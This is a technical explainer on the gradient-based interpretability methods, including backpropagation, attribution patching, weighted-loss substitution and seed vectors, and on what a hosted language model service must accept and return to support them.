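# What a hosted language model must expose for gradient-based attribution and optimization

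## Gradients in a language model and the parts of a request for them

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Interpretability researchers study how the network gets from the text to the probabilities, and several of their methods rely on gradients, which measure how much a small change somewhere inside the model affects a result.

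Computing a gradient this way requires access to the weights. Developers of many commercial models keep the weights secret, and open models can be too large for a university group's machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) puts the memory needed just to run a model with 530 billion weights at one terabyte, spread over many processors. Researchers who lack the weights or the hardware depend on a hosted model, which runs on someone else's hardware and answers requests. They can use gradient methods on it only if the service accepts the instructions and returns the numbers that those methods require.

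### The forward pass

The forward pass is the computation that turns text into next-token probabilities. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, it starts by looking up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. An activation is any vector the model computes internally while processing an input. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

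Each layer makes two additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them as follows, with h for the residual stream and ℓ for the layer:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into proportions that sum to one, and uses those proportions to take a weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix converts the average into the head's contribution to the residual stream.

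The second addition comes from the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry of the expanded vector, and another matrix returns the vector to its original width. Each entry of the expanded vector is a neuron. Heads and neurons are examples of components, the parts of a layer that a method scores separately. In these formulas, Barez and colleagues omit the normalization steps that rescale the vector between operations.

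After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the last step: a softmax function converts logits into probabilities. For a token w with logit z(w), the log-probability is

log p(w) = z(w) − log Σᵥ exp z(v),

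where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A log-probability therefore depends on every logit, while the difference between two logits depends on those two alone.

### The backward pass

A gradient is always the gradient of an objective, a single number that is computed from the model's outputs or activations and that a researcher wants to explain or change. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a natural objective is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". An objective to be minimized is called a loss. The gradient of the objective with respect to an activation has one entry for each number in that activation. Each entry is the rate at which the objective changes as that number changes with the others held fixed.

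One could measure these rates by nudging a number, rerunning the model, and dividing the change in the objective by the size of the nudge. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* why this scales badly. A vector with n entries takes about n runs, so one 4,096-number activation at one layer and one position would take about 4,096. Accuracy also depends on the size of the nudge. A large nudge gives the average slope over a stretch instead of the slope at a point, and with a very small one, rounding error obscures the change in the objective.

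Backpropagation avoids the repeated runs. Baydin and colleagues illustrate differentiation with the function ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes the logarithm (0.693), the product (10) and the sine (−0.959), and combines them into 11.652. The backward pass starts at that result with the value 1 and works towards the inputs. The derivative of the result is 1 with respect to the logarithm and the product, and −1 with respect to the sine. The backward pass multiplies these values by each term's slope with respect to the inputs. For x₁, the logarithm contributes 1/2 and the product contributes 5, giving 5.5. For x₂, the product contributes 2 and the sine contributes −cos(5), about −0.284, giving 1.716.

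The backward pass also computes the derivative of the result with respect to every intermediate value. In a transformer these values are the activations, so one backward pass gives the gradient of one objective with respect to the residual stream at every layer and position, every head's output and every neuron.

The backward pass can start from values other than 1 on a single number. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) describes the general case, in which the backward pass for a function with m outputs starts from a seed vector that holds one weight per output. The pass returns the vector-Jacobian product, which is the seed vector multiplied by the matrix of all derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs, without building that matrix. Each pass takes only one seed vector, so computing separate gradients for every logit would take as many passes as the vocabulary has tokens.

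Gradients require a modest amount of computation. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a full gradient often takes about four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function, and *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) states that this ratio stays below a fixed bound regardless of the number of inputs. Memory is the heavier burden, because the slope of each operation depends on its inputs, so the machine must either keep the forward pass's intermediate results or recompute them. A service that only generates text can discard most of these results as it runs.

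### Gradients of weights and gradients of activations

Training uses gradients with respect to the weights. An optimizer shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which changes the model for every later input. Most of the methods covered here hold the weights fixed and take gradients with respect to activations or input embeddings. Such a gradient applies to one run on one text and gives the effect of a small change to the vector at a particular layer and token position.

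Both kinds of gradient come from the same backward pass, as Baydin and colleagues note for weights and inputs. A single matrix multiplication, y = Wa, shows how they differ. Suppose the backward pass has computed g, the gradient with respect to y. The gradient with respect to the activation a is then Wᵀg, and the gradient with respect to the weights is gaᵀ, which contains every entry of g times every entry of a. If both vectors have 4,096 entries, the activation gradient has 4,096 numbers and the weight gradient has nearly 17 million. Only the activation gradient is needed to continue to earlier layers, so a service can skip computing the weight gradient.

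Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show the arrangement in code, using a toy two-layer network with frozen weights. The researcher marks the first layer's output as requiring a gradient, sums the network's outputs to get an objective, and runs the backward pass. Without the marking, the software would not record the operations the backward pass needs, because all the weights are frozen.

Some methods use gradients with respect to weights rather than activations, including many of those Barez and colleagues survey for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples. Training an adapter (a few small matrices attached to a frozen model) also uses weight gradients, but the weights are the researcher's own, not the host's.

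### Activation patching and its estimate

Activation patching is the standard intervention for testing whether a component matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the Colosseum prompt. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's activation with the saved Louvre activation. The model computes everything downstream from the replaced value. The resulting change in the objective, here the logit difference between the two cities, is that component's patching effect. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the comparison singles out components that handle which landmark it is.

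A patching effect depends on the component, the pair of inputs and the direction of the swap. To illustrate the role of direction, Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that is active only when both A and B are. Putting a corrupted activation into A during a clean run breaks the behaviour, which shows that A is necessary. Restoring A during a corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting A alone has no effect, but restoring it alone repairs the behaviour.

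Patching is exact but slow, because each component on each prompt needs its own forward pass. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, work with models that have tens of thousands of components per layer. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, entry by entry, and sums the products. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) puts the total at two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, because one ordinary backward pass produces every gradient the scores require.

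The estimate would equal the patching effect if the objective changed linearly as one activation moved to the other. The softmax in attention and the nonlinear functions in the MLPs prevent this. Zhang and colleagues define the error as the exact effect minus the estimate, and it can be large. Patching therefore remains the standard for checking gradient scores, and users cannot make that check if a service offers gradients but no way to overwrite an activation.

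### Five choices in a request

A gradient request is a single call to a hosted model for derivatives. In the Colosseum example, the simplest request would supply the prompt, define the objective as the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit, list the outputs of all attention heads, and specify ordinary first derivatives, returned in full. Each of these settings can vary.

The input may include changes to activations as well as text. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value, depends on such changes. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses a baseline of zero and K = 10 intermediate values. At each value, the procedure replaces the activation, recomputes the objective and runs a new backward pass. Text alone cannot set an activation partway between zero and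 its natural value, so the procedure needs write access, which is permission to replace or shift an activation or input embedding during the forward pass.

Researchers also differ in their objectives. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that make the right answer less likely. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses the log-probability of the correct next token. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Some objectives don't use the model's output. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, for example, train a small module on the squared error between its prediction and a layer's activations.

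The third choice is which tensors (arrays of numbers) the service differentiates with respect to. Coarse analyses need only the residual stream. Venhoff and colleagues took its gradient at each layer to decide where a steering vector (a vector added to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour) would have the most effect. They chose layer 12 for all four behaviours in their 8-billion-weight model. Finer analyses use gradients with respect to heads, neurons or sparse autoencoder features. Each such feature is a direction in a learned dictionary, which reconstructs activations as sums of a few directions, so the feature exists only after someone has attached the dictionary to the model.

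A request for gradients also involves a backward rule, the formula for carrying gradients through one operation. Some methods deliberately replace the true derivative. Relevance patching, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it, leaves every forward value intact and alters the backward pass, partly by treating chosen factors as constants. Circuit Tracer, a method that Barez and colleagues review, blocks gradients through intermediate MLP outputs and freezes attention patterns and normalization factors, so that a score captures only the direct influence of one feature on another. The choice of rule also includes the order of the derivative. A Hessian-vector product, the matrix of second derivatives multiplied by a chosen vector, measures how the gradient changes as an activation moves. *When Attribution Patching Lies* uses it to correct first-order scores, which takes two backward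 passes per head and prompt instead of one.

The last part of a request is the form of the answer. For a 1,000-token text and the 32-layer model above, the full gradients of the residual stream after every layer total about 131 million numbers. Many studies keep far fewer. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which looks for the sentence where a model's reasoning commits to deception, multiplies the activation differences between two runs by gradients and sums over token positions to get one number per attention head. A service could compute these scores itself and return only them, if it also has the activations from the second run.

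Attribution methods turn the returned gradients into scores for the model's components, usually by multiplying them by a difference between activations. Researchers then examine or patch the highest-scoring components. Optimization methods use the gradient to adjust a steering vector or a soft prompt (trained input vectors that match no real tokens) by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. They repeat this with a new gradient each time until the loss stops falling, which can take hundreds of requests or a training loop that runs on the host.

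For the second choice, the objective, a host could accept any objective a researcher writes, or at least any seed vector, or it could offer a short menu of fixed losses, such as the log-probability of a text the researcher supplies. A menu is easier to build and police. But it is enough only if researchers can recover the gradients they need from its losses, and the definition of activation patching in Barez and colleagues allows any metric that is a single number computed from the model's output.

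## Which objectives fixed losses can and cannot express

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models, is the negative log-probability of tokens that the researcher supplies. Even if a host offers only this loss, researchers who can choose a weight for each token can use it to get the exact gradient of any differentiable function of the log-probabilities that the service returns, including ratios of probabilities, divergences and comparisons between texts. It can't express a single logit or a quantity measured inside the model. Both results follow from the chain rule.

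### Replacing an objective with a weighted sum

Write a for the activation of interest, y(a) for the outputs that the service returns, and f(y) for the objective. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to a. The chain rule gives

∇ₐ f(y(a)) = Jᵀg, with g = f′(y).

The vector g has one entry per output, and once a forward pass has produced y, it is a list of ordinary numbers. Now treat these numbers as constants and use them as weights in a sum:

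s(a) = g·y(a) = g₁y₁(a) + g₂y₂(a) + … + gₘyₘ(a).

The gradient of s with respect to a is also Jᵀg, so s can serve as a linear substitute for f. The values of s and f usually differ, and their gradients generally agree only at the activation where the researcher computed g. That is enough because each gradient request concerns one activation.

The substitution rests on two facts, which Blondel and Roulet (2024) prove separately in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*. The gradient of a composed function is a vector-Jacobian product whose seed is the gradient of the outer function, and the vector-Jacobian product for a seed u is the gradient of the single number u·y. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* uses the second fact to show that software that differentiates only single numbers can still compute a vector-Jacobian product if the user first forms the weighted sum u·y. Neither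 fact depends on what a is, so the substitution works for activations, input embeddings and adapter weights.

On a hosted model, the procedure starts with a forward call that returns the log-probabilities. The researcher's computer then evaluates the objective and its derivative g, which takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model. A second call requests the gradient of a weighted cross-entropy, −Σ w log p, with each weight w set to −g so that the loss equals s. Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, handles custom losses this way, according to Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions*.

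Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, used the same division of labour to save memory. They trained a text-retrieval model with a loss that compares each text with every other text in a batch, which normally requires holding the whole batch in memory. Their program first runs the model without storing what a backward pass needs, then computes the loss and its derivative with respect to each text's output vector. It then repeats the forward pass a few texts at a time and starts each backward pass from the stored derivatives. On a graphics card with room for 8 examples, they trained with batches of 128 and reached a top-20 retrieval accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 78.4% for a reference model trained on eight cards. They attributed the difference to randomness. The objective can therefore link many texts even if each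 backward pass handles only a few.

### A model with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the final activation h has two entries. The unembedding matrix W has rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and h = (1, 1). The logits Wh are 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to h is that token's row of W minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows. The average here is about (1.24, 0.33), so

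∇ log p₁ ≈ (2, 0) − (1.24, 0.33) = (0.76, −0.33)

∇ log p₂ ≈ (0, 1) − (1.24, 0.33) = (−1.24, 0.67).

Suppose the objective is the first logit minus the second. The normalizing term is the same for every token, so this difference equals log p₁ − log p₂, and g = (1, −1) on the two tokens. Subtracting the gradient of log p₂ from the gradient of log p₁ gives (2, −1). Differentiating the logits directly gives the same answer, which is the first row of W minus the second. The service has therefore also disclosed something about its weights.

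The substitution also handles objectives that are not linear in the log-probabilities. Thinking Machines gives the example of a multiple-choice question where the loss depends only on the probabilities of the answer letters. If tokens 1 and 2 are the candidate answers and token 1 is correct, the loss is −log(p₁/(p₁ + p₂)). Token 1 has 73.1% of their combined probability, so the derivative of the loss is −0.269 with respect to log p₁ and 0.269 with respect to log p₂. The weighted sum of the two gradients is then −0.269 × (2, −1), or about (−0.54, 0.27), which again matches direct differentiation.

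### Conditions for an exact gradient

The weights must be real numbers of either sign. Fine-tuning usually needs only zeros and ones, to mark which tokens count, but the logit difference above needs one positive and one negative weight. North-Shore-AI's *Tinkex.Training.CustomLoss*, the documentation of a client library, makes the requirement explicit by setting the weights to the negative of the computed gradient. If a service accepts only non-negative weights, the researcher can send the positive and negative parts separately and subtract the results. This works only if the service returns the gradients instead of adding them directly to a training update.

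Researchers must also be able to choose the target tokens, including several at the same position. Comparing "Rome" with "Paris" after one prompt requires the service to score both, although the text can contain only one of them at that position. The weighted loss in Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* allows K chosen tokens per position, each with its own weight, and returns the log-probability of each. Researchers need the log-probabilities as well as the weights, because they can't compute g without the log-probabilities that the objective depends on.

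PPO, a standard loss for reinforcement learning, multiplies the ratio of a token's current probability to an earlier one by a number the researcher chooses, called the advantage. If the researcher supplies the current probability as the earlier one, the ratio is 1 and the advantage acts as an unrestricted weight on the token's gradient. But PPO also clips the ratio. The settings in Thinking Machines' *Loss functions in Tinker* give limits of 0.8 and 1.2, so a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage contributes none once its ratio falls below 0.8. A stale or mistyped probability could therefore remove part of the gradient without any error message.

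Averaging is less of a problem because it only rescales the result. Baseten's *Loss functions*, the documentation of another training service, describes an option to divide the summed loss by the number of positions with a valid target and a non-zero weight. A researcher who knows this number can multiply by it to undo the division. But the number changes whenever a computed weight is exactly zero, so gradients from separate calls may be on different scales. Baseten always uses plain sums for custom losses, and its trainer rejects an update that mixes summed and averaged gradients.

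Finally, both calls must carry out the same forward computation. If the second run differs from the first, the service multiplies the first run's g by the second run's J, and the product is generally not the gradient of f in either run. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) rules this out by assuming that identical calls give identical results, and that the client sends the random seed if the model uses randomness. In interpretability work, a researcher who overwrites an activation in the gradient call must make the same edit in the forward call, so the service must accept edits in both. An objective that is linear in the outputs doesn't need matching runs, because its g is the same in every run.

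### Backward passes under three designs

A host could offer a single-token loss, which returns the gradient of one chosen token's log-probability and takes no weights. This still allows arbitrary combinations, because the researcher can collect the gradients one at a time, multiply each by its entry of g and add them up. The price is one backward pass per token. The logit difference in the three-token model takes two passes. A KL divergence over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 passes for a single position in the text. (One of these is redundant, since probabilities sum to one and the gradients, weighted by probability, must cancel.)

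If the host scores only whole texts, the researcher can still isolate the last token's gradient by requesting gradients for the text with and without that token and subtracting. This doubles the number of passes, unless the researcher is comparing several endings to the same text, since they can all share one pass for the common part.

A weighted loss reduces any of these objectives to one backward pass, though some need a forward call first to compute the weights. Let q be a fixed reference distribution and p the model's. The KL divergence Σ q log(q/p) is linear in log p, with weights known in advance, so the researcher can skip the forward call. The reverse divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is not linear in log p, and the researcher needs p to compute its weights, which are p(log p − log q) after dropping a term whose contribution cancels. The result is exact in either direction only if the service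 accepts weights for the entire vocabulary. Thinking Machines' example of training one model to imitate another uses the 20 most likely tokens at each position and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, which changes the objective slightly.

The third design accepts a seed vector at any activation. The researcher names a layer and position, or the logits, and supplies a vector of the same length as the activation there. Zmushko and colleagues describe a version with two calls. One returns the model's activations for an input, and the other accepts the gradient of "an arbitrary loss function" with respect to those activations and returns gradients for the adapter weights. Clients run the last part of the computation, including the loss, on their own machines.

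The number of backward passes for one gradient under each design is as follows:

| Objective | Single-token loss | Weighted loss | Seed vectors at any activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of K token log-probabilities | K | 1 | 1 |
| Divergence over a vocabulary of V tokens | V | 1 | 1 |
| One raw logit | not available | not available | 1 |
| Probe score or feature activation | not available | not available | 1 |

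### Logits and internal objectives

The three-token model shows why fixed losses cannot express a raw logit. Adding the vector (5, 5) to every row of W raises all three logits by 10, so every probability stays the same. The gradient of every log-probability also stays the same, because the average row shifts by the same amount as the individual rows. But the gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (7, 5). Since the original and modified models have identical log-probabilities and log-probability gradients, no calculation on these quantities can recover the gradient of the logit.

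Some methods do use this objective. For example, attribution graphs, which trace how sparse features contribute to a result through the layers of a model, typically target the next token's logit. A researcher limited to log-probabilities could instead target that logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, since the shared shift cancels. In the example this gives (2, 0) − (1/3, 2/3), or about (1.67, −0.67). The centered objective is reasonable, but it differs from the logit alone and needs a weight on every token in the vocabulary.

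The gap is wider for objectives on activations. If h has a third entry with zero weight in every row of W, the rows become (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and the gradient of every log-probability has a zero in third place. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, might read only that entry. The gradient of its score would then be (0, 0, 1), which no weighting of output tokens can produce. In a real model, every direction may affect the output at least slightly, but researchers would still need the derivatives of the later layers to find output weights that imitate a probe. If they could read and write activations, they could estimate the gradient by changing each entry slightly and measuring the probe's score, which takes about one run per entry.

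In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) test whether the distinction matters in language models. In their example, a report quotes harassment, and the model safely continues it with the word "removed". An explanation of that word need not explain how the model recognized the harassment. For each prompt, they build one attribution graph for a probe's score, the dot product of a learned direction θ with the residual stream, and another for the next-token logit. They then switch off the features that appear in only one of the two graphs.

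In the 2-billion-weight model Gemma-2-2B, switching off the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Switching off those found only in the logit's graph changed the token every time but barely changed the score, which was 101.8. Toxicity showed the same pattern in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Switching off the probe-only features in Gemma lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the token in 25% of cases, while in Llama it had almost no effect on the score. The separation evidently depends on the concept and the model, and both models are small. For toxicity, though, a service that offered only output objectives would not have revealed features that this intervention shows to be important.

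Seed vectors make such objectives simple to request. For a linear probe, the seed is the probe's weight vector θ, placed at the layer and position the probe reads. For a sparse autoencoder feature whose activation is a dot product cut off at zero, the seed is the feature's encoder vector when the feature is active, and zero otherwise. For the squared error between an activation and a target, the seed is twice the activation minus twice the target. An objective that combines several layers needs one seed for each layer. The backward pass adds each seed to the gradient when it reaches that layer, so a single pass is enough.

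*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models rather than language models, uses a seed of this kind. It starts from one sparse feature's activation and uses one vector-Jacobian product to compute the contributions of all earlier features and the reconstruction errors. But it also replaces some backward rules, much as Circuit Tracer does. A seed vector cannot change those rules, so a service would need a separate option for them.

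### The missing second-derivative term

The linear substitute is exact only for first derivatives. Blondel and Roulet give the matrix of second derivatives as a sum of two terms, here in the notation used above:

∇²ₐ f(y(a)) = Jᵀ f″(y) J + Σⱼ gⱼ ∇²ₐ yⱼ.

The first term comes from the curvature of the objective and the second from the curvature of the model's outputs. The substitute holds g constant, so its f″ is zero and the first term disappears.

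The multiple-choice loss in the three-token model shows how much this can matter. Its true second derivatives with respect to h are about

(0.79, −0.39)

(−0.39, 0.20).

The substitute is −0.269 times the difference between two logits, both linear in h, so its second derivatives are all zero. A service that computed a Hessian-vector product from it would return zero for every direction, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the gradient stays constant as h changes.

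How much of the second derivative the substitute loses depends on where the researcher's part of the calculation begins. The objective −log p₁ is linear in the log-probabilities, so the substitute loses nothing with weights on log-probabilities. It does lose something with a seed on the logits, because log-probabilities are nonlinear functions of logits. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives the second derivative of this loss with respect to the logits as diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and ppᵀ contains all their pairwise products. In the example, the missing term is the matrix with rows (1.21, −0.51) and (−0.51, 0.22), which is again the whole second derivative. Seed vectors at internal activations therefore allow more first-order objectives, but they can also move more of the curvature out of the host's calculation.

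*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of error in reinforcement learning, where a common substitute loss treats sampled costs as constants. Its setting involves random sampling, so it is only an analogy for hosted gradients. In the paper's toy problem, the objective is 1 + θ − 2θ², where θ is a single parameter. The substitute gives the right slope, 1 − 4θ, but a second derivative of −2 instead of −4. Newton's method divides the slope by the second derivative to choose its step, and with the correct value it would reach the maximum at θ = 0.25 in one step. With −2, the step is twice as long as it should be, so θ lands equally far on the other side of the maximum, and the next step returns it to the start.

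Researchers who need second derivatives, for instance to correct attribution scores, can restore the missing term. Blondel and Roulet show that multiplying this term by a vector v takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The procedure finds how the outputs change as the activation moves along v, multiplies that change by f″, and uses the result as a new seed. The researcher can do the multiplication locally because it involves only the objective. If the host can't compute the change in the outputs exactly, a researcher with write access can estimate it by shifting the activation slightly and running the model again. A simpler alternative is to request the gradient at two nearby activations, recomputing g at each, and divide the difference between the gradients by the distance between the activations. This captures both terms, but its accuracy depends on the size of the shift.

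### Seed vectors or uploaded code

A host could avoid the substitution by running the researcher's own code for the objective. The forward pass, objective and backward pass would then be one calculation, so there would be no second forward run to keep consistent with the first and no missing second-derivative term. The code could also use outputs or activations that the host won't send out, whereas with seed vectors the researcher must receive every value on which a nonlinear objective depends.

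According to Thinking Machines, a gradient call with the second forward pass takes 1.5 times the arithmetic of an ordinary one, but up to three times as long because of how its service schedules the work. Gao and colleagues measured about 20% more time in their own training program. A host could avoid the extra pass by keeping the first one in memory until g arrives, but this would tie up that memory while the researcher's computer works. Linear objectives, such as a logit difference or a probe score, need no preliminary call.

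Data transfer may be the greater burden. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a full-vocabulary divergence at every position of a 1,000-token text requires the service to send 100 million log-probabilities and receive as many weights. For the same text, a seed for the residual stream at one layer would contain about 4 million numbers if the model's activations have 4,096 numbers each. Uploaded code is a few lines long in either case.

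The drawback of running a user's loss function on the server is that the host has to run a stranger's program next to its model weights. Thinking Machines states that Tinker does not send the user's function to the server, which receives only tokens and numerical weights. Numbers of a known shape are much easier to check than a program, and they don't require a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code.

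Keeping the code local does not keep the objective secret. The seed for a linear probe is the probe itself, so an auditor who sends the seed reveals the probe to the host. Zmushko and colleagues observed a related leak when they trained a model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The gradients that the client sent formed clusters by label, so the server could have used simple clustering to find which reviews shared a label. The researchers propose a remedy that works because the backward pass is linear in its seed. The client writes the true seed as a combination of several random vectors, sends each vector in a separate call, and combines the returned gradients using coefficients it keeps secret. This multiplies the number of backward passes by the number of vectors. It also prevents the host from reliably policing objectives by inspecting seeds, since any one seed may be meaningless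 on its own, whereas the host could at least read an uploaded program before running it.

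## What attribution methods require by definition

Attribution methods multiply gradients by differences between activations, but they vary in where those differences come from, which vectors they score, and the points at which they take the gradient. Each method's formula determines these choices, and therefore what a host has to accept and return.

### Attribution patching

Let x be the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and x′ the prompt "The Louvre is in". A component's activation has the value a on x and a′ on x′. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates the patching effect on the objective f with a linear approximation that starts from the unaltered run on x:

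f(a′) − f(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇ₐf(a).

The gradient comes from the run on x because the swap would alter that run. Papers differ on which prompt serves as x. Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt to find which activations from the clean prompt would restore the right answer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, take it on the clean prompt, looking for corrupted-prompt activations that would spoil the answer. A host must therefore let the researcher choose which prompt the backward pass runs on.

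Attribution patching takes one forward pass on x′, then a forward and a backward pass on x. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs about as much computation as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass. That is about 30,000 times less. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch each head at all positions together and split up only the important ones. But the gap widens again for finer components such as neurons, of which the model has 307,200 at each position.

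Each score describes a separate hypothetical swap from the same starting point. Within a layer, the heads' scores add up to the score of the whole attention output, and a head's scores at each position add up to its score for the text. Scores from different layers do not add up this way, because the gradient at an early head already includes the effects its output has through later heads. A sum across layers would therefore count some effects twice.

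The method needs a, a′ and the gradient at the same named places in the model, but it doesn't need write access. a and a′ must have the same shape, so if the prompts differ in length, the researcher has to specify which positions correspond. When there is only one prompt, Marks and colleagues set a′ to zero, which removes the need for a second run.

If the objective does not depend on the comparison prompt x′, a researcher who receives the gradient on x can reuse it for any x′. Each new x′ then takes one more forward pass and no backward pass. A host that returned only finished scores would have to store the gradient or recompute it.

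The scores can also mislead: Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two kinds of failure that hide important components.

### The choice of metric

Papers on patching usually call the objective a metric. The host can't choose it for the researcher, because the metric determines which part of the model's behaviour the scores describe. Nanda's example uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A second prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is unaffected by any component that raises both logits equally, such as one that only detects that a name should come next. If the metric were the log-probability of "Mary" alone, such a component could receive credit.

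Other tasks have many right answers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any ending above 41 makes sense. Its metric adds the probabilities of the endings 42 to 99 and subtracts those of 00 to 41. A logit difference works poorly here because logits are not normalized and sums over groups of different sizes are hard to compare. A host that accepted only one correct token and one wrong token could not express this metric, but a weighted loss over 100 tokens can supply its gradient.

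The KL divergence suits any task because the researcher doesn't have to specify a right answer, but it can make attribution patching fail completely. Suppose the metric is the divergence between a patched run's output distribution p and the unpatched distribution q on the same prompt. The method takes the gradient before anything has changed, when p equals q. The divergence is then at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero, and every component gets a score of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* avoids the problem by using task-specific metrics.

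The failure depends on where q comes from. If q is the model's distribution on the other prompt, p and q differ at the starting point and the gradient is generally not zero. A host that offers a divergence should therefore let the researcher supply the reference distribution. If the host took the reference from the current run without telling the researcher, it would return zero gradients that the researcher could mistake for a finding.

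### Edges between components

Scores for components say which ones matter but not how they are connected. Edge attribution patching, the method that *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* introduces, scores each connection separately. An edge runs from a sender u, such as a head or an MLP, to a later receiver v that reads u's output from the residual stream. With zᵤ and z′ᵤ for the sender's output on the two prompts, the score is

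(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥf,

where ∇ᵥf is the gradient with respect to the receiver's entire input. The receiver's gradient can stand in for the edge's because the input is a plain sum of the outputs of all earlier components. A small change in one term of the sum changes the total by the same amount. One gradient per receiver therefore serves every sender before it.

GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, shows how much this saves. Hanna and colleagues report 32,491 edges, which connect just 157 senders (the embeddings, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) to 445 receiving inputs. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), while each MLP and the final logits have one. About 96% of the edges end at a query, key or value input. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, also splits heads this way and counts more than 79,000 edges in the 2-billion-weight model Gemma-2-2B.

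It matters to score a head's query, key and value inputs separately because queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, while values determine what it copies from them. If an earlier head scores 0.8 through a later head's keys and −0.7 through its values, adding the two would give 0.1 and make an important connection look negligible.

In ordinary model code, all heads in a layer read the same tensor, and the backward pass adds up the gradients from every use of it. To get a separate gradient for each input, the host's software must give each head three copies of its input. The copies must come before the normalization step, because after it the input is no longer a plain sum of the earlier outputs and the formula above no longer applies.

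### Recovering gradients from the residual stream

Suppose a host returns gradients only for the residual stream, before and after each addition. Whether a researcher can recover the others depends on how many components read the stream between two of these points. Write G(h) for the gradient of f with respect to h. Working backwards through the two additions in a layer gives

G(h′ₗ) = G(hₗ) + (gradient at the MLP's input)

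G(hₗ₋₁) = G(h′ₗ) + (sum of the gradients at all query, key and value inputs).

The MLP is the only component that reads h′ₗ within the layer, so subtracting G(hₗ) from G(h′ₗ) gives the gradient at the MLP's input. The subtraction doesn't require the weights, but it loses accuracy in 2-byte precision when the two gradients are nearly equal. In the Pythia models that Marks and colleagues study, however, attention and the MLP read the same residual stream in parallel, so subtraction gives only their combined gradient.

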